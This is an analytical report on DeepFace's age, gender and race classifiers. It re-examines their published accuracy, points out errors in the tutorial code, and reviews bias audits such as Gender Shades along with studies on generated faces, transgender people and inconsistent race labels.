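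The 24.3% figure is suspiciously high for a model with an MAE of 4.65 years. If the errors followed a bell curve, only about 7% of estimates would fall within half a year of the label. The model must have been exactly right on many faces and far off on others, which could happen if it had been trained on some of the test photographs. The code makes a new random split every time it runs, so continuing to train a saved network after a restart would put old training images in the test set. Duplicate portraits could also cause this overlap.

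The image counts in Serengil's tutorial are inconsistent. It lists 6,673 test images, but the printed accuracy works out to exactly 1,646 correct out of 6,774, and the gender results cover 6,647 images. At least some of the scores probably come from separate runs.

### Why 4.65 years is too optimistic

Serengil used the same test images to choose which version of the network to save and to score it, so the chosen version may have done well on them partly by luck. Rothe and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 10% of their training images to decide when to stop training. The effect on DeepFace's score is probably small, perhaps one or two tenths of a year, because an average over more than 6,000 images doesn't vary much by chance.

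A bigger problem is that the training and test images came from the same collection. The tutorial, but not the README, also reports a test on photographs from elsewhere. Serengil ran the age model on 1,079 test images from ChaLearn Looking at People, the competition that the ETH Zurich group had won. The MAE rose to 7.89 years, 70% higher than the published figure.

Part of the increase may come from the labels. ChaLearn labels each photograph with an apparent age, the average guess of at least ten people, whereas Serengil trained the model on real ages. Rothe and colleagues show one 65-year-old whom the raters took for 51. A difference in the mix of ages is a less likely cause, since Rothe and colleagues found similar age distributions in the Wikipedia and ChaLearn photographs.

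Networks also tend to reproduce biases in their training data. Rothe and colleagues trained one network on ChaLearn and another on MORPH, a set of mug shots with especially many people in their early twenties and around 40. The MORPH network's age estimates for the ChaLearn photographs still formed two peaks, much like the ages in the mug shots.

DeepFace also prepares photographs differently from the tutorial. ETH Zurich's crops include a margin of 40% of the face's width and height on every side, because Rothe and colleagues found that some context improved the estimates. Serengil trained on those crops, stretched to a square. By default, DeepFace crops the picture to the detector's box and adds black padding. Users can restore a margin with the `expand_percentage` argument, but Serengil's tutorial includes no test of how the crop affects the estimates.

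The printed code also divides pixel values by 255 when it loads a new photograph, but not when it prepares the training images. The listing may be missing a line, since a model trained on values up to 255 would not work properly on values up to 1.

For new photographs, 7.89 years is a more realistic first estimate of the age error than 4.65, although it was measured against people's guesses of age. Later tests by other researchers, which compare several toolkits on the same photographs, are a better basis for choosing a toolkit.

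### The claim to be near human level

Serengil also scored the model with ChaLearn's own measure, the ε-error, on which lower is better. The model scored 0.387, and the competition's organisers reported 0.34 for people. Serengil concluded that the model was close to human level, but that conclusion depends on a mistake in the code.

According to Rothe and colleagues, the error for one photograph is

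ε = 1 − exp( −(*x* − μ)² / (2σ²) )

where *x* is the model's estimate, μ is the average of the raters' guesses and σ is their standard deviation. A miss counts for less when the raters disagreed. If they guessed 36 on average with a standard deviation of 4, an estimate of 36 has an error of 0, an estimate of 40 has an error of 0.39, and an estimate of 44 has an error of 0.86.

Serengil's printed code leaves out the "1 −". For the same three estimates it would return 1, 0.61 and 0.14, so a perfect estimate gets the worst score. This contradicts the tutorial's explanation that the error is 0 when the estimate equals the raters' average. With the missing term restored, the average error is 1 − 0.387, or 0.613.

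Rothe and colleagues' other results support the correction. On the competition's validation images, their methods with an MAE between 7.0 and 8.5 years had ε-errors of about 0.55 to 0.65. A method with an ε-error of 0.388 had an MAE of 4.24 years, far below the 7.89 that Serengil measured.

| Entry on the ChaLearn test images | ε-error |
|---|---|
| ETH Zurich, first place | 0.265 |
| People | 0.34 |
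| Fifth place | 0.373 |
| Tenth place | 0.594 |
| DeepFace's age model, corrected | 0.613 |

The corrected score is much worse than the human score and slightly worse than the tenth-placed team's. The comparison with the teams is somewhat unfair to Serengil, because DeepFace's model wasn't trained on the competition's photographs. The winners, for instance, trained 20 networks on those photographs and averaged their estimates. The human score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to replace human raters.

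The 4.65-year figure doesn't show human-level accuracy either. Rothe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people guessed real ages with an MAE of 6.30 years on MORPH and 4.70 on FG-NET, a collection that includes many children. People's accuracy evidently depends on the photographs, and the tutorial has no human score for the Wikipedia portraits.

### More errors on women than on men

For gender, the tutorial has a full confusion matrix:

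| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (1,971) | 1,873 | 98 | 5.0% |
| Men (4,676) | 72 | 4,604 | 1.5% |

The published precision and recall are for women. With this many faces, chance can't explain the gap between the two error rates. Men made up 70.3% of the test images, so a program that labeled every face "man" would be 70.3% accurate. The imbalance also slightly raises the published accuracy, which would be 96.7% with equal numbers of women and men and the same error rates.

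The lower accuracy on women may come from the training data. Serengil split the images at random, so the training set was probably about 70% men as well, and the code didn't balance it. Other causes are possible, such as greater variety in women's hairstyles and make-up, and the tutorial doesn't show which causes were responsible.

These error rates have little effect on a count of women when men are the majority, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The model labelled 29.3% of people in the test set as women, when the true share was 29.7%. In a collection that is 90% women, the same error rates would lead the model to label 85.7% of people as women.

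The gender score has the same weaknesses as the age score. For age there is the ChaLearn result, but the tutorial gives no gender score on photographs from another source. It also doesn't break the gender score down by skin tone, which made a large difference in tests of other gender classifiers.

### Whether DeepFace still uses these models

Serengil and Özpınar described the attribute models in a 2022 conference paper, *HyperExtended LightFace*, but in November 2026 the package page for DeepFace version 0.0.104 still listed the 2019 scores and named the tutorial as their source.

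*Recent Releases of deepface*, a collection of release notes on Ecosyste.ms, covers versions 0.0.81 to 0.0.95 and lists no retraining of the age or gender model. It also lists a change that lets both models process several faces at once, which should not affect the estimates.

The sizes of the weight files also fit the original design. Hodfa71's copy of the age model (*deepface-weights / age_model_weights.h5*) is 539 MB, and a network with 101 age outputs should need 538.7 MB at four bytes per weight. Hodfa71's copy of the gender model (*deepface-weights / gender_model_weights.h5*) is 537 MB, as expected for two outputs. A retrained network of the same design would be just as large, so the sizes don't prove that the weights are the same. But the documentation lists the same scores and there is no sign of retraining, so DeepFace most likely still uses the 2019 models.

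The software around the models has changed more. Since version 0.0.85, DeepFace has aligned faces before cropping them instead of after, and version 0.0.92 changed how it handles faces near the edge of a picture. Either change can alter the crop that the age model receives, so two versions may give different ages for the same photograph. Many versions are in use at once. According to download statistics from October 2026, the most popular version, 0.0.100, accounted for less than a fifth of the previous quarter's downloads. A study that reports ages from DeepFace should therefore give the version number as well as the detector.

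## Gender misclassification, from Gender Shades to tests of DeepFace

In Serengil's own test, DeepFace's gender model mislabelled women about three times as often as it mislabelled men. Research on commercial products had already shown that error rates can also differ greatly among women.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered in April and May 2017. They needed photographs with a wide range of skin tones and enough women, so they compiled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Most of the politicians face the camera with a neutral expression or a smile, which should make the portraits easy to classify.

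A dermatologist assigned each face one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru then merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", partly because a type judged from a photograph can easily be one step off. They based the gender labels on each person's name, title (such as Mr or Ms) and portrait, so the labels record perceived gender.

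| Share mislabelled | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but between 61% and 72% of the errors, depending on the product. Skin tone alone doesn't explain this, since Face++ classified darker-skinned men as accurately as lighter-skinned men.

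The African portraits were mostly of lower quality than the European ones, which could have caused the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the 437 South African portraits separately, because these were sharp, consistent and varied in skin tone. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set and made no errors on the other groups. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so the perfect score for that group is weak evidence, but poor photographs clearly did not cause the error rate for darker-skinned women.

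In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. They also added two more companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Darker women mislabelled | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

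The companies did not have the portraits, but the original paper gave enough detail for them to assemble a similar set, so some of the improvement could be specific to pictures of this kind. Even so, Microsoft and Face++ removed most of the gap within seven months, so photographing dark skin does not make such a gap inevitable. Nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, but in 2018 they scored about as well as the companies named in the original paper had in 2017.

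### The industry's reply

The Security Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (updated July 2026) that people cite *Gender Shades* as evidence about the wrong technology. The study tested software that labels a face as male or female, but critics often cite it as proof that face recognition "misidentifies" dark-skinned women 35% of the time, which would mean confusing one person with another. The association adds that the 2017 products in the study are long out of date.

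Both points are correct. Face recognition needs its own tests, and the association cites some by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2026, each of the 100 best recognition algorithms was more than 99.5% accurate for Black men, Black women, white men and white women on police photographs.

*Gender Shades* tested gender labeling directly, so its results are relevant to anyone who wants to use DeepFace for that task. Face-recognition scores don't measure how well a tool labels gender. Microsoft has improved its product since the study, but DeepFace most likely still uses gender weights from 2019, so its users don't benefit from those improvements.

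The pattern also persisted after the 2018 updates. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports tests of three gender classifiers (Amazon's, Microsoft's and an open-source one) on MORPH, the collection of mug shots. All three were least accurate on African-American women.

The association also repeats IBM's claim that its own version of the study found an error rate of 3.5%, not 35%. IBM counted only the faces for which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini counted every face that the software labelled, and found an error rate of 17.0% for darker women. IBM's figure would be relevant to a user who discards all the less confident labels, but this can distort the data. IBM's confidence was lowest for darker women in the 2017 test, so their faces would probably be discarded first.

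### DeepFace on generated faces

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, tested DeepFace, InsightFace and FairFace on 26,400 artificial faces. They made half with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, and half with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The prompts had the form "Front photo of a [attribute] [race] [gender]", except for neutral prompts, which left out the attribute. They covered three races (Asian, Black and white), two genders and ten attributes in opposite pairs (attractive and unattractive, happy and unhappy, intelligent and unintelligent, sociable and unsociable, trustworthy and untrustworthy). Each generator made 200 images per prompt. The researchers cropped every image to the face to remove clothes and background, and counted a gender label as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt.

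These are the results for the neutral faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Labelled correctly | Asian women | Black women | White women | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 61.0% | 32.5% | 56.0% | 51.1% | 99.6% |
| InsightFace | 90.0% | 39.5% | 57.0% | 80.9% | 87.5% |
| FairFace | 100% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.8% | 98.9% |

DeepFace labelled about half of the women, and two thirds of the Black women, as men. It almost never labelled men as women.

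Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The three groups of women are the same size, so the figure for all women should be their average. For InsightFace that average is 62%, not the published 80.9%, and for DeepFace it is 49.8%. Doh and colleagues also write that FairFace scored at least 95.5% for women of every race, but their breakdown lists 95.0% for white women, a difference of one image in 200. These inconsistencies don't change the ranking of DeepFace and FairFace.

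On neutral faces from the newer generator, DeepFace correctly labelled the gender of 76.5% of women overall, 58.5% of Black women and all men. FairFace correctly labelled 99.8% of women. The classifiers had not changed, so the improvement must come from the pictures. Neutral women look younger and more polished in the newer pictures.

### The link with attractiveness

Adding one word to the prompt changed the scores for women a great deal. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 faces they were:

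| Women described as | DeepFace | InsightFace |
|---|---|---|
| happy | 68.7% | 84.8% |
| unhappy | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| intelligent | 64.0% | 76.2% |
| unintelligent | 18.5% | 32.8% |

FairFace's lowest score for women on these faces was 91.3%, also for "unhappy". For men, DeepFace scored at least 98.5% with every attribute and both generators. InsightFace had the worst result in the study, correctly labelling only two of 200 faces (1%) of unhappy Black women from the newer generator.

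Doh and colleagues connect these errors to attractiveness. They turned each face into an embedding, once with ArcFace and once with CLIP, a general-purpose network for images and text. For each attribute they then calculated

*L* = (average distance to the "unattractive" faces) − (average distance to the "attractive" faces)

within the same race and gender. A positive *L* means that the faces are more like the attractive set. Happy, intelligent, sociable and trustworthy faces mostly had a positive *L*, and their opposites a negative one. The women whom DeepFace and InsightFace mislabelled most were therefore also those whose faces were closer to the generator's idea of an unattractive woman. Nobody rated the faces for attractiveness, so the result concerns what the generator draws when given that word.

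Attractiveness is probably not the direct cause, because on faces from the newer generator InsightFace labelled 49.2% of the women described as "unattractive" correctly, compared with only 12.3% of the "unhappy" women. Expression, age or make-up would explain the results better. In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, an earlier study of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 faces, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) noted that the women in most of the negative categories looked older, had neutral or downturned mouths and often wore no make-up. They called for a further experiment to separate these influences.

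### How far the result applies to real photographs

The study takes each face's "true" gender only from the prompt used to generate it. An image generator can ignore part of a prompt or draw an ambiguous face, and cropping then removes clothing and other clues. Some of the "women" might look like men to any human observer, and Doh and colleagues did not have people check the faces.

FairFace's results suggest that such faces were a small minority. Its labels matched the prompt for 91.3% of the unhappy women, compared with 11.3% for DeepFace. At least 80% of those faces therefore contained enough information for FairFace to give the intended label when DeepFace did not, so much of the difference must come from the classifiers.

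DeepFace generally does better on photographs of real people, so its exact percentages shouldn't be applied to them. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports 81.5% accuracy for DeepFace and 97.0% for FairFace on 739 laboratory portraits.

These errors matter for research on generated images, where DeepFace is a common tool. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), a study of gender stereotypes in 8,100 such images, used DeepFace to count men and women and got 76.4% men. The researchers argued that if the true share were 50%, only an implausibly large error, all in one direction, could explain that figure. But at the error rates Doh and colleagues measured on neutral Stable Diffusion 2.1 faces, DeepFace would label a half-female group as 74% men. One of the researchers on the stereotype study checked 50 images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48, so the study's images may have been easier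 to classify, but 50 images are too few to establish that for every generator and occupation.

### Possible causes

The mix of training photographs is the best-supported explanation. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, retrained several networks on two collections and tested them all on FairFace's test photographs. One of the networks, a version of VGGFace, is a close relative of DeepFace's gender model. Its results were:

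| Training photographs | Men | Women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, 53% men, seven races | 92.5% | 90.8% | 82.4% |
| UTKFace, 59% men, four races | 90.1% | 79.9% | 72.4% |

Accuracy was about two points lower for men and eleven points lower for women when the training photographs came from UTKFace, the less balanced collection. The UTKFace training set was also only about an eighth the size of the other, and the test photographs came from FairFace, which could also have lowered accuracy. But these differences might be expected to affect men too, so the imbalance probably explains some of the drop for women. DeepFace's training portraits were about 70% men, making them less balanced than either collection.

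Training on balanced data did not help everyone equally. Two of the networks that Krishnan and colleagues trained on FairFace, VGG-16 and VGG-19, were more accurate on women than on men in almost every racial group, but not among Black people. Every network was least accurate on Black women, averaging 74.9% after training on FairFace and 60.6% after training on UTKFace. More careful balancing may narrow the gap further. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) describes a training dataset that balances 189 combinations of age, race and gender. For a classifier trained on it, the largest gap in recall between racial groups was less than half the gap for the next-best dataset.

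Krishnan and colleagues suggest that face shape explains the rest. They marked 68 points on each of several thousand faces and had a program sort the faces into two clusters. It put 92% of the Black faces in one cluster and 63% of the others in the second. When they sorted only the Black faces, men and women did not separate well, which they took as a sign that the two are harder to tell apart. This evidence is thin because the positions of such points also depend on the angle of the head, and the researchers didn't check whether the women who resembled men were the ones whom the networks mislabelled.

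Skin colour by itself seems to matter less than *Gender Shades* might suggest. Krishnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Vidya Muthukumar, who altered only the skin tone in the parliamentary portraits and found that the labels hardly changed. Buolamwini and Gebru had themselves warned that dark skin might go together with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

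Make-up is a likely candidate among those styles. Muthukumar and colleagues found that classifiers depend heavily on the eyes, lips and cheeks, where people wear make-up. They also found that hair length did not predict errors, but *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification* (2025) cites other research on the same portraits that linked the errors to hair length, facial hair and age.

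Hair could matter more for DeepFace than for other classifiers. Its training photographs had a wide margin, which usually includes the hair, but the library crops new photographs more tightly by default. Doh and colleagues also cropped their images to the face. If the model learned to treat long hair as a sign of a woman, a tight crop would make it label more women as men, which is the error it made. None of the studies described here tested this, but a user could by running the same photographs with and without a margin.

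The decision threshold also affects who gets mislabelled. Because DeepFace reports the higher-scoring gender, its threshold is 0.5, and a woman whose face scores 0.45 for "woman" is labelled a man. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would correct that label but would also mislabel a man who scores 0.42 for "woman". On the neutral faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace mislabelled 49% of women and 0.4% of men, so a lower threshold would probably correct many women's labels while mislabelling few additional men. The exact numbers depend on the individual scores, which Doh and colleagues did not publish.

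Buolamwini and Gebru criticised Microsoft and Face++ for returning only a gender label, which left customers unable to adjust the threshold for assigning it. DeepFace also returns scores, so its users can adjust the threshold if they keep those scores and have a sample of their own photographs with known labels. A single threshold would still leave differences between groups, because DeepFace's scores were evidently much less favourable to Black women than to Asian women.

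### Transgender and non-binary people

All the tests so far treat everyone as a man or a woman and rely on an observer or a prompt to determine which. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, used people's own descriptions instead. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags people had used to label their posts, kept only clear pictures of a single face, and ran four commercial classifiers on them.

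| Labelled correctly | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

The services labelled nearly 30% of the trans men as female, about twelve times the error rate for photographs tagged #man. The true gap between transgender and other people may differ slightly, since some people who used #man or #woman may also be transgender. People who announce a transition on Instagram may not be typical of trans people either. Microsoft's figure for #woman covers only 100 photographs.

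The other three hashtags were #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. Scheuerman and colleagues gave every service 0% for these by default, because "male" and "female" were the only possible answers. One person had written in capitals that nobody should call them "girl" or "she", and all four services labelled them female.

DeepFace was not among the products tested, so these percentages can't be transferred to it, except for the zero, which applies because DeepFace also has only two gender classes. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) still relies on the 2019 figures to describe how classifiers treat transgender people. The Security Industry Association dismisses such tests, as it does *Gender Shades*, because labelling is not identification. That distinction is correct, but it doesn't help anyone who uses the labels.

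### Whether a face shows gender at all

Better training data might reduce the errors on trans men and women, but many critics think the task itself is mistaken. They argue that gender depends on how people identify, which a network can't determine from a photograph because it shows only physical features and presentation, such as a beard or lipstick. Two people can look alike and have different genders, and one person can look different from day to day without changing gender. *Fairness through Feedback* takes this position and proposes that people should be able to correct the system's label.

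Scheuerman and colleagues also cite interviews by Hamidi and colleagues in which transgender people worried that automatic gender labels could harm their safety and well-being. Some of the Instagram captions describe the distress of being called "sir" in a shop, and a machine could repeat that experience many times a day. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that a correct label might please some trans men and women.

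The argument is strongest against using the output as a record of identity, and weaker against using it to study perceived gender. Audits also need some gender labels. Buolamwini and Gebru called the two-class scheme reductionist but used it because the products did. Without it, they could not have shown that the products often misclassified darker-skinned women.

Clarifai comes closer to describing what its software measures by calling the attribute "gender appearance" and returning "masculine" or "feminine". Scheuerman and colleagues want companies to replace gender classification with labels such as "long hair" or "make-up", according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). Anyone can check such labels against the picture, but a researcher could not use them to count the women in a collection.

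## Estimating race with FairFace and DeepFace

DeepFace's race model learned its six classes from FairFace, Karkkainen and Joo's photo dataset. The classifier they trained on it is usually called FairFace too.

### How the photographs got their labels

Karkkainen and Joo started from the US Census Bureau's categories. They treated Latino as a race, on the grounds that people can judge it from a face, although many researchers consider it an ethnicity. They also separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces because these groups looked clearly distinct to them. With white and Black, this made seven groups. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders after finding very few examples, so neither the FairFace model nor DeepFace can label members of those groups correctly.

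The FairFace collection has 108,501 faces, mostly from a large set of Flickr pictures, with some from Twitter and online newspapers. To keep white faces from dominating, Karkkainen and Joo first labelled 7,125 random faces, estimated the mix of races in each country's pictures, and then adjusted how many faces they took from each country. Once they had enough white faces, they stopped using pictures from the United States and Europe. Many of the non-white faces therefore come from other parts of the world and may not be typical of, say, Latino or Asian Americans.

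Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three new workers judged the face, and Karkkainen and Joo discarded the picture if the new workers didn't agree either. Requiring two matching answers out of three is a weak test, since three people choosing at random among seven races would produce a match 39% of the time (1 − 6/7 × 5/7). To catch mistakes, Karkkainen and Joo trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the pictures for which its prediction differed from the label. This check would miss mistakes that the model had learned from the workers.

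The labels describe perceived race. The collection leaves out the pictures that people found hardest to label, so it is a slightly easier test than ordinary photographs.

### Accuracy by group

Karkkainen and Joo tested their model on faces from three other sources: 5,000 from Twitter users in France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, 8,000 from news outlets, and 8,000 from a set of protest and crowd pictures. Mechanical Turk workers labelled these too. The table lists recall averaged over the three sources, both for the full model and for a version trained on only 9,000 FairFace pictures.

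| Group | 9,000 training pictures | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| White | 88.5% | 92.8% |
| Black | 75.6% | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 64.1% | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 54.4% | 74.2% |
| Indian | 53.1% | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| Latino | 28.1% | 24.7% |

The model was not much better on Latino faces than random guessing, which would get 14% right. Its overall accuracy was still 81.5% because most of the test faces were white (about 69% of those from news outlets, judging from the published scores). If the test had included equal numbers from each group, the same recall figures would give an accuracy of 64%.

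The model's gender labels were about equally accurate for white faces (96.2%) and non-white faces (95.1%), but its race labels were not, although Karkkainen and Joo describe its accuracy as balanced across races. The collection still improved on earlier ones. On the same test photographs, models trained on the older collections UTKFace and LFWA+ correctly labelled the race of 47.9% and 34.8% of non-white faces, compared with 63.9% for the full FairFace model. The version trained on 9,000 pictures reached 56.4%, and both older collections contain more pictures than that, so size alone doesn't explain the advantage.

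### DeepFace's six classes

In another tutorial, *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras*, Serengil describes building DeepFace's race model. The FairFace files had about 86,000 training and 11,000 test pictures. Serengil merged East Asian and Southeast Asian into one class, leaving six classes, and retrained VGG-Face the same way as for age and gender.

Serengil tested this model more carefully than the age model, setting aside 12% of the training pictures to decide when to stop training and using the test pictures only at the end. Accuracy was 68% on both the set-aside pictures and the test pictures. A program that labelled everybody Asian would score about 29%, since the merged class covers two of seven groups of similar size. The 68% is a fair estimate for pictures like those in FairFace, but the tutorial has no test on pictures from another source.

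DeepFace's README lists scores for age and gender, but the result for race is only in the tutorial. About a third of the race labels were wrong in testing.

Serengil also tried adding pictures from UTKFace. Because UTKFace puts Latino and Middle Eastern people into a class called "Others", Serengil had to move FairFace's Latino and Middle Eastern faces into that class too. Accuracy rose to 72%, but Serengil thought the gain was too small and trained the final model on FairFace alone.

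Much of the gain could have come from merging the classes. In a hypothetical test on 100 Latino and 100 Middle Eastern faces, a model labels 45 of the Latino faces correctly and 20 as Middle Eastern. It labels 40 of the Middle Eastern faces correctly and 25 as Latino. Its accuracy is 42.5%. If both groups count as "Others", the faces it confused between the two groups also count as correct, and its accuracy rises to 65% with no change to the network.

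Merging race classes also raises measured accuracy in real tests. Karkkainen and Joo reported 88.3% recall for Asian faces when East and Southeast Asian counted as one group. On the 739 laboratory portraits in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, DeepFace scored 70.0% with five race classes and 79.7% after the researchers merged Indian and Latino. The merge changed about 72 people's labels from wrong to right without any change to the model. An accuracy figure for race therefore means little without the list of classes and the number of faces in each.

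### Which faces DeepFace mislabels

In *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, Riccio and Oliver (2022) ran DeepFace on 5,000 FairFace pictures from each of the seven groups. It correctly labelled 80.0% of Black, 78.2% of Asian and 69.3% of white faces, but only 39.5% of Middle Eastern ones. Indian and Latino faces fell in between. Serengil had kept only about 11,000 pictures for testing, so DeepFace had probably trained on most of these 35,000. Its recall on new photographs is likely to be lower.

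Other than white faces, Middle Eastern and Latino faces got the highest average "white" scores from DeepFace, at 27.7% and 20.7%, compared with 4.4% for Black faces. Riccio and Oliver then ran it on copies of the pictures with Instagram beauty filters. The average "white" score rose for every group, reaching 35.4% for Middle Eastern faces, and accuracy fell for every group except white people. DeepFace will therefore probably label too many people white in a collection of filtered selfies.

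The FairFace model did very badly in the same study, with a recall of 15.7% for Southeast Asian faces and 40.0% for Indian ones. These scores are suspiciously low for pictures from the model's own training collection. Riccio and Oliver may have prepared the pictures in a way the model wasn't designed for.

DeepFace does much better on generated portraits. In *Embedding Arithmetic*, Sambandham and Schön (2026) made portraits with the image generator FLUX, and DeepFace, choosing among six classes, matched the race in the prompt for 88.4% of them. This was probably an easier test, because an image generator prompted for an Indian man tends to produce a typical one. Even on these portraits, the FairFace model often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian, so Sambandham and Schön left both groups out of their main experiments.

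The four-class and seven-class versions of the FairFace model can assign different races to the same face. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) shows a referee whom the four-class version labelled white, with a probability of 94%, and the seven-class version labelled Latino, with a probability of 62%. The four-class version has no Latino option, so this disagreement isn't a malfunction. The researchers avoided most of the problem by asking only whether a person was Black, and they counted anyone as Black if either version labelled them Black.

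### Are the models or the categories at fault?

Some of the errors are specific to DeepFace. On the laboratory portraits, with the same five classes, the FairFace model scored 86.6% and DeepFace scored 70.0%. But both models do poorly on some of the same groups, and more data doesn't always help. In Karkkainen and Joo's tests, training on the full collection instead of 9,000 pictures raised recall by 20 points for Middle Eastern faces but lowered it by three points for Latino faces.

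Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether face datasets label race consistently. They trained a separate classifier on each of four datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW), all of which have white, Black, Asian and South Asian classes. If the datasets defined each race the same way, the classifiers should mostly agree about a new face.

They agreed only partly. The classifier trained on BFW was 90.3% accurate on other BFW pictures but 64.1% accurate on FairFace. The one trained on FairFace transferred best. Its accuracy fell from 85.7% on other FairFace pictures to an average of 81.0% on the other collections.

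A classifier could also fail on a new collection because it had seen too few similar faces. To check this, Khan and Fu split each collection into three parts and trained a classifier on each. Even with a third of the data, classifiers from the same collection mostly agreed with one another more than classifiers from different collections did. Khan and Fu concluded that the collections follow conflicting rules about who belongs to which race. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because pictures in one collection also share a source and a style, which could make classifiers trained on them agree.

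Khan and Fu measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the share of pairs of classifiers that agree on a face and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If 85% of pairs agree and chance would produce 25%, κ is 0.80. Khan and Fu also collected pictures of two ethnic groups from each race's home region, and found large differences within every race:

| Race | κ for the race | More consistent group | Less consistent group |
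|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Asian | 0.73 | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asian | 0.645 | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| White | 0.615 | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |

Khan and Fu think the collections contain stereotypes. On this view, Black has the highest score because the collections include few East Africans, not because Black people are easier to recognise. Each ethnic group had only 27 to 49 pictures, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between Koreans and Filipinos is too wide to be due to chance. A collection with equal numbers of each race can still leave out most of the variety within a race, and an overall score for Asian faces is a poor guide to how a model will label Filipinos.

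People have similar difficulty judging race from faces. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, 19 volunteers each looked at 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six races, and chose a race from their first impression. Their choices matched the prompt for 97% of Black, 96% of Asian and 89% of white faces. They labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern, and Latino faces as Middle Eastern almost as often as Latino.

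The researchers found the same overlap inside the FairFace model. For each pair of races they calculated

*S* = *d* / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

where *d* is the distance between the average embeddings of the two races, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how widely the faces of each race spread around their own average. *S* was between 5.96 and 7.02 for pairs drawn from white, Black and Asian. For pairs drawn from Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern it was between 0.11 and 0.48, which means that the averages were much closer together than typical faces of the same race.

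The researchers' evidence doesn't quite support their conclusion that nobody could reliably separate these three groups by appearance, whatever the classifier. They treated the race named in the prompt as the true race, although they noticed that some generators drew Indian faces that looked Latino. The embeddings also came from the FairFace model, so they show only that this model fails to separate the groups.

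However, photographs of real people provide some support. In *The India Face Set*, Indian and American participants judged the ethnicity of Indian and white faces. When they were wrong, they chose Middle Eastern or Hispanic/Latino 54.65% of the time.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a counterexample, a race classifier with 87.3% accuracy. Latino and Middle Eastern were among its best classes, with recall of 91% and 92%. But it has an extra class, "unclear", which probably absorbs many of the ambiguous faces, and its test pictures came from the same collection as its training pictures. The result suggests that a model can recognise typical members of these groups if it can label the rest "unclear". DeepFace has no such class and always picks one of its six races.

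For Latino people, the main problem seems to be the category itself. It refers to a region and a culture, and Karkkainen and Joo point out that an Asian immigrant in Latin America can be Latino. Improving the network would not make that visible in a face. The poor result for Southeast Asian faces and DeepFace's low score on white faces look more like faults that better training could reduce.

Observers' judgements of race also often differ from what people say about themselves, especially for some groups. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compares the race that observers recorded for about 966,000 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients with the patients' own answers. The observers presumably had more information than a cropped photograph provides, yet their records matched for only 35.3% of Asians and Pacific Islanders and 31.8% of American Indians and Alaska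 Natives, compared with 97.6% of white and 94.0% of African American patients.

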